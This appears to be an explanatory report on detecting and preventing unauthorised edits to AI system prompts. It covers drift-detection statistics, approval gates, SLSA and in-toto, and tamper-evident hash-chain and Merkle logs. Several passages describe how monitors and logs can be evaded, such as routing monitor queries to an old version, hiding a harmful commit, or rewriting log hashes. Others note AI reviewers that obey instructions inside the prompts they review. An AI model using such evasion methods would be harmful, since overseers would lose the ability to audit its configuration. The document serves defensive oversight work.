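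Scoring several qualities separately can reveal damage that a single overall score would miss. Maiorano also compared an ordinary prompt with a revision that added policy reminders and a stricter output format. The revision was faster and sorted tickets about as accurately as the original (29.2% against 29.5% on customer-support tickets, and 40.8% against 39.3% on IT tickets). However, averaging the three runs of 200 tickets for each version shows that the share of answers following policy fell by about eight points on both kinds of ticket. One of the deliberately damaged prompts had caused a drop of the same size on customer-support tickets.

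Tests aimed at the change itself work better still. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied code that language models had repaired after an update to the software it depended on. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of the wrong repairs, compared with 6.5% once one input exercised the documented change. The same probably holds for prompts, so someone who edits the instructions about medicines should add test questions about medicines. A reviewer who can see the changed lines can insist on such questions, but they help less if the edit's stated purpose conceals its real one.

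The score must also be able to register the damage. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often a new version changes the type of outcome, for example by refusing a request that the old version answered:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t selects for request x. The measure takes little compute and finds requests worth checking, but as *RADE* points out, it cannot detect a change in an answer's content. If someone edited a prompt so that the model praised one company's products, the model would still answer every question, and D would be zero.

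### Detecting an edit from outside

Customers who can't see an edit can still send the same questions on different days and compare the answers. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed all its tests one day and a version that failed one test the next. The study interprets this as a sign of a silent change. One differing answer is weak evidence, since answers vary even without an edit and the model might have produced both on the same day.

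A two-sample test compares the gap between two sets of answers with the gaps that chance alone produces. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an influential version for language models. Their similarity score k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average k within set 1) + (average k within set 2) − 2 × (average k between the sets)

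If nothing has changed, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. The auditor can estimate how large the result could be by chance by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating it. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each from each version, the test detected compressed or watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial services tested that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024.

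Newer methods need far less text. Some services return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its likeliest next tokens. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x", requested one token in reply, and repeated this ten times for each version. Their statistic is the average gap between the two sets:

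S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

For token i, aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities in the two sets, and n is the number of different tokens observed. Shuffling again shows what chance can produce. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one such request every hour would cost about 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, return log probabilities.

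*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in services that return only text. It uses "border inputs", prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At temperature 0 a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on a border input, tiny differences in calculation make it switch between the two. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it always gives the same one. The method sends each prompt three times and uses five prompts, because three answers to a single tied prompt will all match a quarter of the time by chance (2 × ½³). If the ties are even, all five will look broken by chance only about once in a thousand checks.

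The table compares the methods by AUC, the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | What the service must return | Answers per check | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 250 | 0.67 |
| Log probability tracking | Token probabilities | 10 | 0.92 |
| Border inputs | Text | 15, after 250 to set a baseline | 0.90 |

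The border-input score comes from a somewhat different set of models and changes, so the small gap between the last two rows means little. More importantly, the benchmarks behind these scores altered the models' weights, by further training, deleting some weights or adding noise, and included no prompt edits. In principle a prompt edit should be detectable too, because the system prompt precedes every message, even a lone "x". An edit about one rare subject might therefore shift the token probabilities measurably even if a broad test of behaviour missed it. But if the service inserts an instruction only when the subject comes up, the reply to "x" would not change.

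*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested prompt changes directly by keeping the weights of five small models fixed and changing only the system message. Model Equality Testing reported a difference for three of the five models when the added message was a single space, and for four when it was a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Wang and colleagues count these results as false alarms because they wanted to know whether a service had swapped the model, but the same results are correct detections for someone looking for undisclosed prompt edits.

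Combining tests can help identify what changed. Wang and colleagues' test offers the model several equivalent tools and records which it picks. With 1,000 queries per service, it distinguished all 630 pairs of different models but detected the added system messages in only 1 of 15 trials. If the model's output text changes but its tool choices do not, an edited prompt is a more likely explanation than a new model. Services also report how many tokens they processed, and a count higher than the auditor's own suggests hidden instructions. In a scan of 75 services, 44% departed from the model's official message format. Replacing one instruction with another that has the same number of tokens would not change the count.

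Outsiders can run a sharper check when they know what the prompt should be. Prompt Detective, a method described in *Don't Change My View* (2025), compares a service's answers with answers from the same model running under a known prompt. It converts the answers to numerical vectors, measures how similar the two sets' averages are, and tests the difference by shuffling answers between the sets. In principle, readers of xAI's published prompts could have used it to check whether the live bot was using them, provided they had access to the same model with the same tools and sampling settings.

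### From the laboratory to a live service

Outside the laboratory, auditors rarely learn whether a change they detected was real. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They contacted four providers, of which two declined to give details and two did not reply. Border-input monitoring of 53 services over 23 days found eight changes. A public changelog directly confirmed one of them, Together AI's replacement of one Mistral model with another.

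An alarm shows that something changed and roughly when, but not what changed, who changed it or whether anyone had approved it. If the company's log has no entry from around that time, an investigator has reason to suspect an unlogged edit. Showing which prompt a server had loaded would require cryptographic evidence from the server itself.

The log-probability monitoring found no changes at 19 OpenAI services, but it raised an alarm only for very large shifts, so smaller edits could have gone unnoticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly criticizes earlier studies because none reported the smallest change it could detect.

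The monitors may also miss edits like those to Grok. Both studies by Chauvin and colleagues cite the Grok incidents as a reason for monitoring, but they tested services for developers, and the Grok edits affected the bot on X.

Staged rollouts make detection harder still, because only some requests reach the new version. When Wang and colleagues secretly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, their test no longer detected the swap once half the requests went to the real GPT-4o. A release to 5% of users would be much harder to detect. Someone who controlled routing could also recognise the monitor's queries and send them to the old version.

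The experiments on wording show that a small edit can do serious damage with the weights unchanged, but the effects varied too much between models and tasks to predict what the same edit would do elsewhere. Most of the models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and the classifier and default effort stayed fixed during the tests. A company can repeat such an experiment on its own service by changing one line and holding every other setting fixed, but its customers can't, because they see only the combined effect of everything that changed that week.

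## How version control and approval gates work, and where they fail

To change one line of a prompt and hold everything else fixed, a company has to know the rest of the configuration, which is difficult when the settings are spread across several systems. A common design in software security puts all the settings in one versioned file, requires a second person to approve each new version, and has the servers reject any version without that approval. Google uses this kind of gate for its code. The same design can work for prompts if the servers repeat the check every time they load new settings.

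### One file and one hash

Take the assistant that looks up trains to Lyon. Its bundle, the single file holding its serving configuration, might contain:

- the model identifier;
- the system prompt, with every optional piece of text and the condition that switches it on;
- the version of each safety classifier, and the score above which it blocks a request;
- the temperature, top_p and default effort;
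- the tools the model may use, and which of them need a person's approval.

A hash of the weights is a safer identifier than a name, because a supplier can give an old name to a new model. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) recommends hashing a model's weights immediately after training, storing the hash in several safe places and regularly checking that the weights still match it.

A program then computes one hash for the whole bundle, so that the reviewer, the test server and the live server all refer to the same combination of settings. One setting can undo another. For example, if someone raises a classifier's blocking score from 0.5 to 0.9, the classifier will block far fewer requests, and a colleague who reviews only the prompt won't know.

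The drawback is that any edit, even an added comma, gives the bundle a new hash and voids the old approval. On a large service, dozens of people may want to edit different settings on the same day. The company can make this easier by keeping each setting in its own file and listing the files' hashes in a manifest. The manifest's hash then covers every setting, but people who write the prompt only have to edit the prompt file.

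### How Git ties a version to its past

Git, the most widely used version-control program, already works like this. It names each file by a hash of the content plus a short header. In an example from its manual, Git stores the words "test content" under a 40-character name that begins d670460b. A folder is a list of file names and hashes, so the folder's own hash covers every file in it. A commit, or saved version, covers the folder, the previous commit (its parent), the author, the time and a message. Slightly simplified, the hash of commit n is

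hₙ = H(folderₙ, hₙ₋₁, authorₙ, timeₙ, messageₙ)

where H is the hash function. Suppose Monday's commit contains an unapproved instruction, and colleagues add commits on Tuesday and Wednesday. If someone later removes the instruction from Monday's commit, its hash changes. Tuesday's hash depends on Monday's, so it changes too, and so does Wednesday's. Anyone who noted Wednesday's original hash can detect the rewrite. The same goes for dates. As Santilli explains in a Git tutorial, nobody can change the timestamp of a past commit without changing every commit after it.

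A commit's hash does not show that the author's name or the date is true, because the author's own computer supplies both. An employee could commit under a colleague's name, and the hash would still be valid. SLSA's *Source*, part of an open specification for protecting software from tampering, therefore requires the hosting platform to identify people by its own login system and to record who made each change to a branch. It also requires the platform to block forced updates, which replace a branch's history with a different one whose hashes are all valid.

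According to the Linux news site LWN, a chain of commits is no more secure than the hash function it uses, and Git has used SHA-1 since the beginning. Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes how an insider could use such a pair to have a harmless file reviewed and then submit a malicious one. Git's developers plan to make the stronger SHA-256 the default for new repositories in version 3.0, but DeployHQ's *Git 3.0 on the Horizon* reports that GitHub still did not support SHA-256 repositories in September 2026. Meanwhile, a company can compute a SHA-256 hash of each bundle itself and have the approval refer to that hash.

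### From approval to a running server

The remaining steps use digital signatures. A signature is a number that a program computes from some data and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. A release could go as follows:

1. The author proposes a new bundle, and the platform shows how it differs from the live one.
2. Someone other than the author approves the bundle, and the platform attaches the approval to its hash.
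3. A test server runs the evaluations on the bundle with that hash and signs the results.
4. A release service checks the approval and the results. It then signs the hash together with a sequence number and an expiry date.
5. Before loading the bundle, each live server recomputes the hash and checks the signature, the number and the date. If any check fails, the server keeps its current bundle and raises an alarm.

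Attaching the approval to a hash stops an author from showing a colleague a good version and then submitting a bad one. However, an author can still add a harmful instruction in one commit and remove it in the next, so that the reviewer, who sees only the net change, finds nothing wrong. SLSA lists this as a threat because the harmful version stays in the approved history. The danger is greater for prompts if the release tool can load any commit by its hash, since an insider could then choose the harmful one. In the design above, the release service signs only the bundle that the reviewer saw.

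The sequence number stops an insider from reinstalling an old bundle, whose signature is still valid, to bring back a weakness that colleagues have since fixed. It also adds a step to legitimate rollbacks, because the release service has to sign the old bundle again with a new number.

A valid signature proves that someone with the release key signed that exact bundle, but not that the reviewer read the change or that the tests were any good.

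### The theory behind the gate

The ideas come from bookkeeping. In a paper presented in April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had concentrated on the secrecy the military wanted and neglected the integrity businesses needed. A workshop met in response that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

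A well-formed transaction is a change that people can make only through a program that keeps the data consistent. For example, a clerk runs a program that debits one account and credits another by the same amount, instead of typing in new balances. A permission in the Clark-Wilson model therefore names a user, a program and the data on which that user may run it. For a prompt, these might be an engineer, the release service and the bundle. The model rules out letting the engineer also edit the prompt's database row directly.

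The model also bars anyone who certifies a program as correct from using it, so the people who certify the release service should not release prompts through it. Programs under the model must write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct each transaction.

Under separation of duties, the same person can be an author and an approver, as long as nobody approves their own work. A clerk, for example, may prepare some payment vouchers and issue cheques for different ones. A small prompt team can share the work in the same way, but the system then has to check that the author and approver of every change are different people. The rule protects against one person acting alone, but not against two people who collude.

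### Google's gate

In December 2019 Google published a paper on Binary Authorization for Borg, the gate that controls which programs may run on its servers. Borg runs Google's services, including Search and YouTube, and Google says it launches more than 4 billion containers (packaged programs) a week. The post announcing the paper, *Protecting programmatic access to user data* (2019), defines insider risk to include an outsider who has taken over an employee's credentials. A gate can't distinguish that outsider from a malicious employee, because both use a valid account.

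Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes the system as it stood in May 2024. Most of the company's code is in one repository, where at least one engineer other than the author must approve each change. The build system signs a certificate that lists the sources, the build settings and the hash of the result. When an employee asks Borg to run a program, Borg's central controller checks the program against the policy for its service. The controller issues the cryptographic credentials that the program uses to identify itself to other services only after this check. The check applies even to employees with permission to deploy. By default, settings supplied at deployment need the same review as code, and so does any change to the policy. Another process rechecks running programs at least once a day.

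Services without sensitive data can have looser policies or turn the gate off, and a few others can opt out if they justify it. Google also found that review before deployment does not suit some work, including the iterative development of machine-learning code, for which it uses other controls that the document does not specify. Prompt writing is similarly iterative, but the document doesn't mention system prompts. Google's use of the gate at its scale shows that such a check is practical, but the document gives no figure for how many insider edits it has stopped.

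The deploy-time check happens when a program starts, so it does not cover settings that the program reloads while running. The blank fields that brought down much of Google Cloud in June 2025 spread this way through a database, even though the gate was already years old. A harmful prompt could spread the same way, so the server has to check a prompt's signature every time it loads the prompt.

### SLSA and in-toto

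Google put the main ideas of its gate into SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. Version 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025), added four levels of rules for writing and reviewing source code. Level 1 requires version control, so a prompt in an ordinary database row would not meet it. Level 2 adds a protected history with evidence of who changed what and when. At Level 3 the platform enforces the company's own rules, such as mandatory tests, and at Level 4 two trusted people must agree to every change.

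Under SLSA, a company that claims one of these controls must show that the control has operated without a break since a stated version. This rule is aimed at administrators who turn off the review requirement, submit a change and turn the requirement back on. After such a gap, the control's continuous operation must be counted from a new starting point. But the evidence comes from the hosting platform, so it is only as trustworthy as the controls on the platform's own administrators. SLSA also lets a company erase history for legal or privacy reasons without leaving a public record. It recommends requiring an administrator and at least one other trusted person to do this.

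A second framework, in-toto, developed by researchers at New York University, checks that the right people carried out each step in the right order. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source infrastructure projects, gave in-toto its highest maturity rating in April 2025 (CNCF, 2025). The stable specification, version 1.0, dates from June 2023. According to in-toto's *Specifications*, the project is separately developing the Attestation Framework, a format for signed statements. GitLab's *Go*, an automated update request, includes the release notes for its version 1.2.0.

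in-toto (2023) explains the method with an example. Alice, who owns a project, signs a plan that authorises Diana to write a script and Bob to package it. Diana and Bob each sign a record of the files they received and produced. Before installing the package, the customer's computer checks that the script Bob packaged matches the one Diana wrote. If Bob altered it, the check fails. For a prompt, the steps would be writing, approval, testing and release, and the live server would do the customer's checking.

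Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019) explain in *in-toto security self-assessment* that an attacker who steals the key for a testing step can forge a pass, while one who steals the project owner's key can replace the whole plan. They recommend keeping the owner's key offline and requiring several keys for important steps. in-toto gives no protection if a server skips in-toto's check. An insider who cannot get a bad prompt approved may therefore try to change the list of approved keys or the program that checks signatures, so changes to either need their own approval gate.

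### Finding every write path

Even if the train assistant's prompt is in a repository with Level 4 review, one employee working alone might have several ways to change what the model receives.

| Write path | What the employee could do | What would block it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository | Submit a new prompt | Approval by a second person |
| Vendor console | Publish a new version through a form | Servers that load only signed bundles |
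| Database | Edit the row that holds the prompt | Servers that load only signed bundles |
| Feature flag | Switch on an old piece of text for some users | Flag values and optional text inside the bundle |
| Upstream code | Add text after the server has checked the bundle | Code review, and a later check on the assembled prompt |
| Deployment credentials | Install server software that skips the check | A gate on server software, like Google's |

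One way to measure the protection is to count the people who would have to cooperate. If changing the prompt through path i takes at least cᵢ people, the strength of the whole system is

S = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

In the example, a change through the repository takes two people. If a change through the database takes one, S is 1. Adding a third reviewer to the repository or closing every path except the database leaves S at 1. The count is crude because it treats a silent edit and one that sets off an alarm as equally attractive. But it explains why the Grok edit of May 2025 could go live at a company that already reviewed prompt changes.

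Checking signatures on the server blocks unapproved changes made through either the console or the database. An employee can still alter the database row, but the servers won't load the altered text because it has no valid signature. Upstream code is harder to control because it can add text after the check, as happened with the retired instructions in Grok's prompt in July 2025. The last check should therefore come just before the text reaches the model. By then the prompt may include the date or the user's name, so the server has to verify each fixed piece and its position separately, and log the parts that vary.

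To find the paths into the running server, engineers can trace each of its inputs back to its source and list every person and program able to write to it. They can then test each path by trying to add a harmless code word to the live prompt. If the word appears there, the path is open. Forethought recommends a more ambitious test for AI developers, in which a designated team tries to defeat all the safeguards under realistic conditions. The list needs regular updates because engineers keep adding tools.

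The list should also include the suppliers' staff. In one of SLSA's examples, an employee of a code-hosting company sends altered files to one customer's build system and the normal files to everyone else. The customer's approval gate would not catch this unless the customer's servers checked the files against hashes that its own reviewers had signed.

### Designing the emergency path

A gate without an emergency path would encourage engineers to build a secret one. Google's gate has an override for outages and for failures of the gate. The engineer must give a reason, which is logged with a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check still looks for programs deployed this way, though Google does not describe any automatic expiry.

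The emergency path can be narrower for prompts. An on-call engineer could act alone to restore an approved bundle, switch off a tool or make a classifier stricter. These changes can annoy users but are unlikely to help an insider much. New wording is riskier, so the servers could return to the previous bundle unless a second person confirms the change within 15 minutes. If the assistant handles 100,000 conversations an hour, that limit would let a lone insider reach about 25,000, compared with 400,000 if nobody checked the change for four hours.

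The notice should go out immediately to people outside the editor's team, and the editor should not be able to turn it off. It should include the exact change, because people would learn little from a message like "Emergency prompt update" in a busy chat channel.

Automatic expiry keeps temporary edits from becoming permanent, but it can bring a fault back. In April 2025, OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt to reduce flattery before it had finished rolling back the model. If the older prompt had returned before the rollback was complete, it would have made the flattery worse. Warning staff before an edit expires, and letting them extend it with a second person's approval, would reduce this risk. The company can also choose in advance which approved bundle the servers fall back on, since the most recent one may have caused the emergency.

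On the next working day, someone who was not involved in the emergency edit should review it using the automatic snapshot, then either put it through the normal process or remove it. The reviewer should also check how often each team uses the emergency path. If a team uses it every week, the normal process is probably too slow, or an engineer is using the emergency path to avoid it.

### When approval becomes a formality

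A reviewer with forty requests waiting may approve them all without reading them. SLSA currently has no remedy for this, or for a reviewer who colludes with the change's author or is tricked by them. It also gives the example of a team that merges 60 changes an hour into one branch. Each version is current for about a minute, so reviewers have only that long to check the next change against it. One remedy is to collect approved changes and merge them as a batch. A batch of prompt changes then needs its own tests, because instructions that work separately can do harm together, as one of Anthropic's did when combined with others in Claude Code.

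Companies usually handle an overload of reviews by sorting changes by risk. Suppose a company makes 60 configuration edits a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. If a program can clear 45 of them, reviewing the other 15 takes five hours. The company could then require one reviewer for ordinary wording changes, and two for changes that loosen classifiers, widen tool permissions, or affect instructions about politics, medicine or the company itself.

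If some changes get easier review, an insider will try to have a harmful edit classified as one of them. In SLSA's example, a company exempts documentation from review, and an attacker submits a malicious program named help.md. SLSA advises removing such exceptions. That is probably too strict for a busy service, but the example is a good reason to limit easier review to changes that a program can check completely, such as restoring an approved bundle or moving a number within an approved range. Changes to prompt wording should not qualify, because even deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. The author of a change should have no say in how it is classified.

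A company can also measure whether its reviewers are paying attention. It can occasionally submit an edit with a deliberate fault, block its release in advance, and count how many reviewers catch the fault.

### When the boss wants the edit

Separation of duties assumes that the second person is free to refuse a change, but an approver who reports to the person requesting it may not feel able to. SLSA's Level 4 requires two trusted people but has no rule about who manages them. If the company decides to harm its customers, SLSA offers no technical remedy, and customers have to judge for themselves whether the company has enough to lose to deter it.

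Part of the difficulty is that executives are supposed to decide what a product does. A chief executive who wants the assistant to recommend the company's own hotels may be making an ordinary business decision, and the edit will pass any gate if two people genuinely approve it. The gate still ensures that someone else knows about the edit and that the record names the people involved. A junior reviewer might find it hard to refuse an edit like the February 2025 rule that shielded Musk and Trump from criticism, although xAI said Musk had no part in that rule.

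Extra approvers help less when they share a boss, because if one gives in to pressure to approve an improper request, the others are likely to as well. If three approvers each had a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one refusal would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single approver. With a shared boss, it would probably be lower than 49%. One approver from a separate reporting line may be worth more than two from the same team.

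Forethought regards senior executives as the most serious threat inside AI companies, because they have broad permissions or can demand them. It proposes dividing development among teams, requiring several people to approve sensitive access, and having more than one person review code. It also recommends independent boards, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers. For prompt changes, a company could require a signature from a security officer whom the head of the product cannot dismiss, or have an outside auditor hold one of the keys that control the gate's policy.

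Nobody has tested how well these measures hold up against a determined chief executive. Forethought is mainly concerned with future AI systems that have secret loyalties, a far more extreme problem than a slanted prompt, and it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It argues that they are still worthwhile because one person cannot remove some of them, such as government oversight, and others become harder to remove once staff see that they are well justified and add little burden. This seems right for approval gates. An executive who owns the servers can eventually get any prompt onto them, but would first have to order engineers to dismantle the gate, and those engineers would know what had happened.

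### AI agents as authors and reviewers

If an engineer tells an AI agent to rewrite a prompt and then approves the result, the record shows a separate author and approver, but only one person has made a decision. SLSA describes the same weakness with older kinds of automation, where someone controls both a personal account and a robot account. It suggests either barring robots from contributing or reviewing, or requiring more human reviews.

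SLSA and in-toto differ on whether a machine can approve a change. SLSA defines a "trusted person" as a human, so a change needs two humans to satisfy Level 4. A company can exempt a "trusted robot" from this rule if nobody can alter the robot's code alone. That exemption suits a program that copies files between repositories better than an agent that writes new instructions. The in-toto framework lets a script carry out any step and doesn't check whether a plan is secure, so a company could satisfy it without a human approving anything.

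A sensible rule is to treat whoever instructed the agent as the author of the change and require someone else to approve it. If the agent runs on a schedule, the author is whoever can change its instructions. As agents write more of the changes, a company that applied this rule strictly would soon need many reviewers and would be tempted to use agents for some of them.

An AI reviewer is independent only if the author of a change cannot influence it. The reviewer has its own system prompt, model and settings, so an insider could weaken it and then submit a harmful edit. Its configuration therefore needs a separate bundle and separate approvers. If an AI wrote the change, a reviewer running on the same model may overlook the same faults. Different models miss different faults, as Anthropic found with its caching bug. The reviewing model might also follow the instructions in a prompt it is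 reviewing.

AI reviewers are most useful as an added check that can block an edit or send it to a person. They are least safe when their approval replaces a person's on a high-risk change, because that removes someone who might have refused or told a journalist. Forethought argues that separate human teams should control different stages of development even after AI can do all the work, because a chief executive could otherwise replace employees with obedient systems. If that happened, an edit might carry valid signatures from ten AI agents, and an investigator would have to find out who wrote each agent's instructions.

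## How a tamper-evident log works and what it can prove

An investigator trying to find out who wrote an agent's instructions needs a change record that nobody has rewritten. The people with the most access to that record are often under investigation themselves, or are close colleagues of those who are. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since about 1990, at first for inventors' notebooks and electronic wallets. Their methods let someone who distrusts a company's administrators check whether those administrators have altered old entries, provided that a small piece of data left their control beforehand.

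### Linking each record to the one before

A laboratory notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages, so a scientist can't add or remove one without leaving traces. Digital files have no similar protection. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to date files so that even the company issuing the dates could not falsify them. In the simplest time-stamping service, the company keeps a dated copy of every document. If clients send a hash instead, the contents stay private, but the company could still backdate a file for a favoured client.

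The solution was for the company to include details of the previous request in each certificate and to tell each client who made the next request. The company can't date a certificate in the future, because it doesn't yet know which requests will come just before it. It can't backdate one either, because other clients already hold the certificates that followed at the time, and those don't mention the new document. A sceptic can call the next client, then the one after that, and compare certificates. The only fraud left is to invent a chain of certificates so long that the sceptic stops checking before reaching the end.

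The company Surety has used the idea since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes photographs of Haber in 2018 with Surety's latest hash at the time, printed in the *New York Times*. A forger would have had to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper to rewrite the chain unnoticed.

### Four prompt edits in a chain

A log of prompt edits can use a simpler link, much like the one between Git commits:

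h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash stored with entry i. The latest hash, called the log head, depends on every entry so far.

Suppose the log for the train assistant contains four edits. Real hashes are too long to work out on paper, so we give each edit a number and replace H with a toy formula. We multiply the previous hash by 31, add the edit's number, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. The chain starts from 0.

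| Edit | Number | Original hash | Hash after the insider's repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Add the refund rules | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Shorten the greeting | 45 | 417 | 417 |
| 3. Recommend one rail company first | 83 | 49 | (deleted) |
| 4. Correct a station's name | 27 | 549 | 990 |

The insider who made the third edit later deletes it. Anyone who recalculates the chain now gets 990 for the last edit, while the log still contains 549. This mismatch would expose the deletion, so the insider overwrites 549 with 990. The log is now consistent, and no inspection of it will reveal the deletion. A colleague who wrote down 549 beforehand can still prove that the log has changed.

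The colleague doesn't need to have seen any of the edits, and nobody can recover the missing third edit from the number 549. But if someone else kept a copy of that edit, and putting it back into the chain produces 549 again, that is strong evidence that the copy is genuine.

The toy formula makes it easy to find two inputs with the same hash, which is called a collision. An innocent edit with the number 1,080 would give the same hash as the third edit, because 1,080 is 83 plus 997. The insider could swap one for the other and leave every later hash unchanged. A real hash function must not have this weakness, because the log's protection depends on how hard collisions are to find. Haber and Stornetta point out that if someone breaks the hash function, all the time-stamps issued earlier become doubtful too. They recommend renewing old records under a stronger function before that happens.

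Deleting the newest entry is even easier. If the insider removes only the fourth edit, the log ends at 49 and needs no repair. A head copied before that edit won't reveal the deletion, so the time between copies matters. If the company sends its log head outside once an hour, an insider may have almost an hour to make an edit, reverse it and remove both entries.

### Keys that the machine erases

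Some machines can't send out a log head every few minutes. Bellare and Yee studied the problem in 1997. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with first defining the goal that someone who takes over a machine should be unable to insert, alter, delete or reorder entries from before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey proposed a similar design in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998).

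Their log adds a message authentication code (MAC) to each entry. A MAC is a short code that a program computes from some data and a secret key, and nobody can produce the right code without the key. Leaving out the encryption that the design also provides, the machine does this for entry i:

Z(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i))

A(i+1) = H(A(i))

A(i) is the key for that entry and Z(i) is its code. As soon as the machine writes the entry, it hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Hashing works in only one direction, so nobody can calculate an old key from a newer one. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every code.

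Suppose the insider takes over the machine after the fourth edit and finds only A(5). Deleting the third edit moves the fourth into third place, where it needs a code made with A(3), a key that no longer exists on the machine.

The insider can still delete the third and fourth edits together. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted computer to notice this the next time it contacted the machine. Ma and Tsudik object that it won't unless it knows how many entries to expect. Both are partly right, because the shortened log passes every check but can't be extended, since the insider has no key for a new third entry. People would soon notice that entries had stopped on a busy service, but it might take weeks on a quiet one. Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to combine all the codes into a single running code and erase the individual ones, so that an insider who shortens the log has no valid code for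 the shortened version.

They also found a fault in how a visiting auditor would check the log. In the original procedure, the trusted computer confirmed only the latest code, on the assumption that it covered all the earlier entries. But an insider with the current key can rewrite old entries, recompute the chain and make a valid code for the end of it. The older codes no longer match, but only checking every one of them will reveal this.

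Erasing keys protects a log better against an outside attacker than against an administrator. The method assumes that the machine worked as intended up to some point and erased its keys. Whoever installed the software might have saved the first key, and anyone who controls the trusted computer also has it. Anyone with that key could forge the whole log.

### From a chain to a tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the machine writing the log is never trustworthy and must keep proving that it has not changed past entries. This assumption suits insider threats better. To prove that a randomly chosen event belongs to a log of 80 million events, a machine using a hash chain has to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB, while the paper's design needed about 3 KB.

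The log is based on a Merkle tree. In a log of eight entries, the program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one hash is left. In the diagram, "3–4" is the hash that covers entries 3 and 4.

```
                  1–8 (log head)
              /                  \
           1–4                    5–8
         /     \                /     \
      1–2       3–4          5–6       7–8
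     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    1     2   3     4      5     6   7     8
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *RFC 9162*, give the exact rule for one widely studied version:

leaf = H(0, entry)

node = H(1, left, right)

The 0 and the 1 distinguish the two kinds of hash, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

An inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log. To prove this for entry 3, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: 4, 1–2 and 5–8. The person checking then does the following:

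1. Hash entry 3 to get hash 3.
2. Combine hash 3 with hash 4 to get 3–4.
3. Combine 1–2 with 3–4 to get 1–4.
4. Combine 1–4 with 5–8, and compare the result with the log head.

If the two are equal, entry 3 is in the log in that position. The checker has not had to see any other entry.

A consistency proof shows that an older log is the unchanged beginning of a newer one. Suppose an auditor saved the log head when there were six entries. That head combined hashes 1–4 and 5–6. There are now eight entries, and the operator supplies hashes 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The auditor combines 1–4 with 5–6, which must give the old head. The auditor then combines 5–6 with 7–8, and 1–4 with the result, which must give the new head. If an insider had deleted the third edit after the auditor saved the old head, hash 1–4 would have changed, and no set of hashes could satisfy both checks.

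An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree above the leaves. A tree with 20 such levels holds 2²⁰ entries, or just over a million, so a proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the number of levels.

A company may not need a tree for its prompt edits alone. At a thousand configuration changes a day, a log takes almost three years to reach a million entries, and an auditor could easily download them all. Crosby and Wallach accept that a chain is workable when there are few events or when every auditor receives all of them anyway. The tree becomes useful if the company also logs which settings it used for each conversation. At 100,000 conversations an hour, the log would grow by 876 million entries a year, but a proof over a year's entries would need only 30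 hashes. The 2009 prototype added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, far more than the roughly 28 a second this log would need.

A tree can also help an auditor find suspicious entries without reading everything. In what Crosby and Wallach call Merkle aggregation, each node also carries a summary of the entries below it, and the hashes cover the summaries. For prompt edits, the summary might be the lowest number of approvals received by any edit below the node. Suppose entry 3 had one approval and the other seven entries had two. An auditor looking for edits with fewer than two approvals would skip entries 1–2 and 5–8, whose summaries are both two, and find entry 3. The operator can't omit entry 3 from the results without causing a hash mismatch. But the company has to choose what the summaries record when it creates the log, and the summaries are only as accurate as the entries.

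### Public logs for website certificates

The best-known tamper-evident logs record website certificates, the files that let a browser check that it has reached the real site. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these certificates. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Under a system called Certificate Transparency, authorities submit certificates to public append-only logs, where the bank can look for any it never requested.

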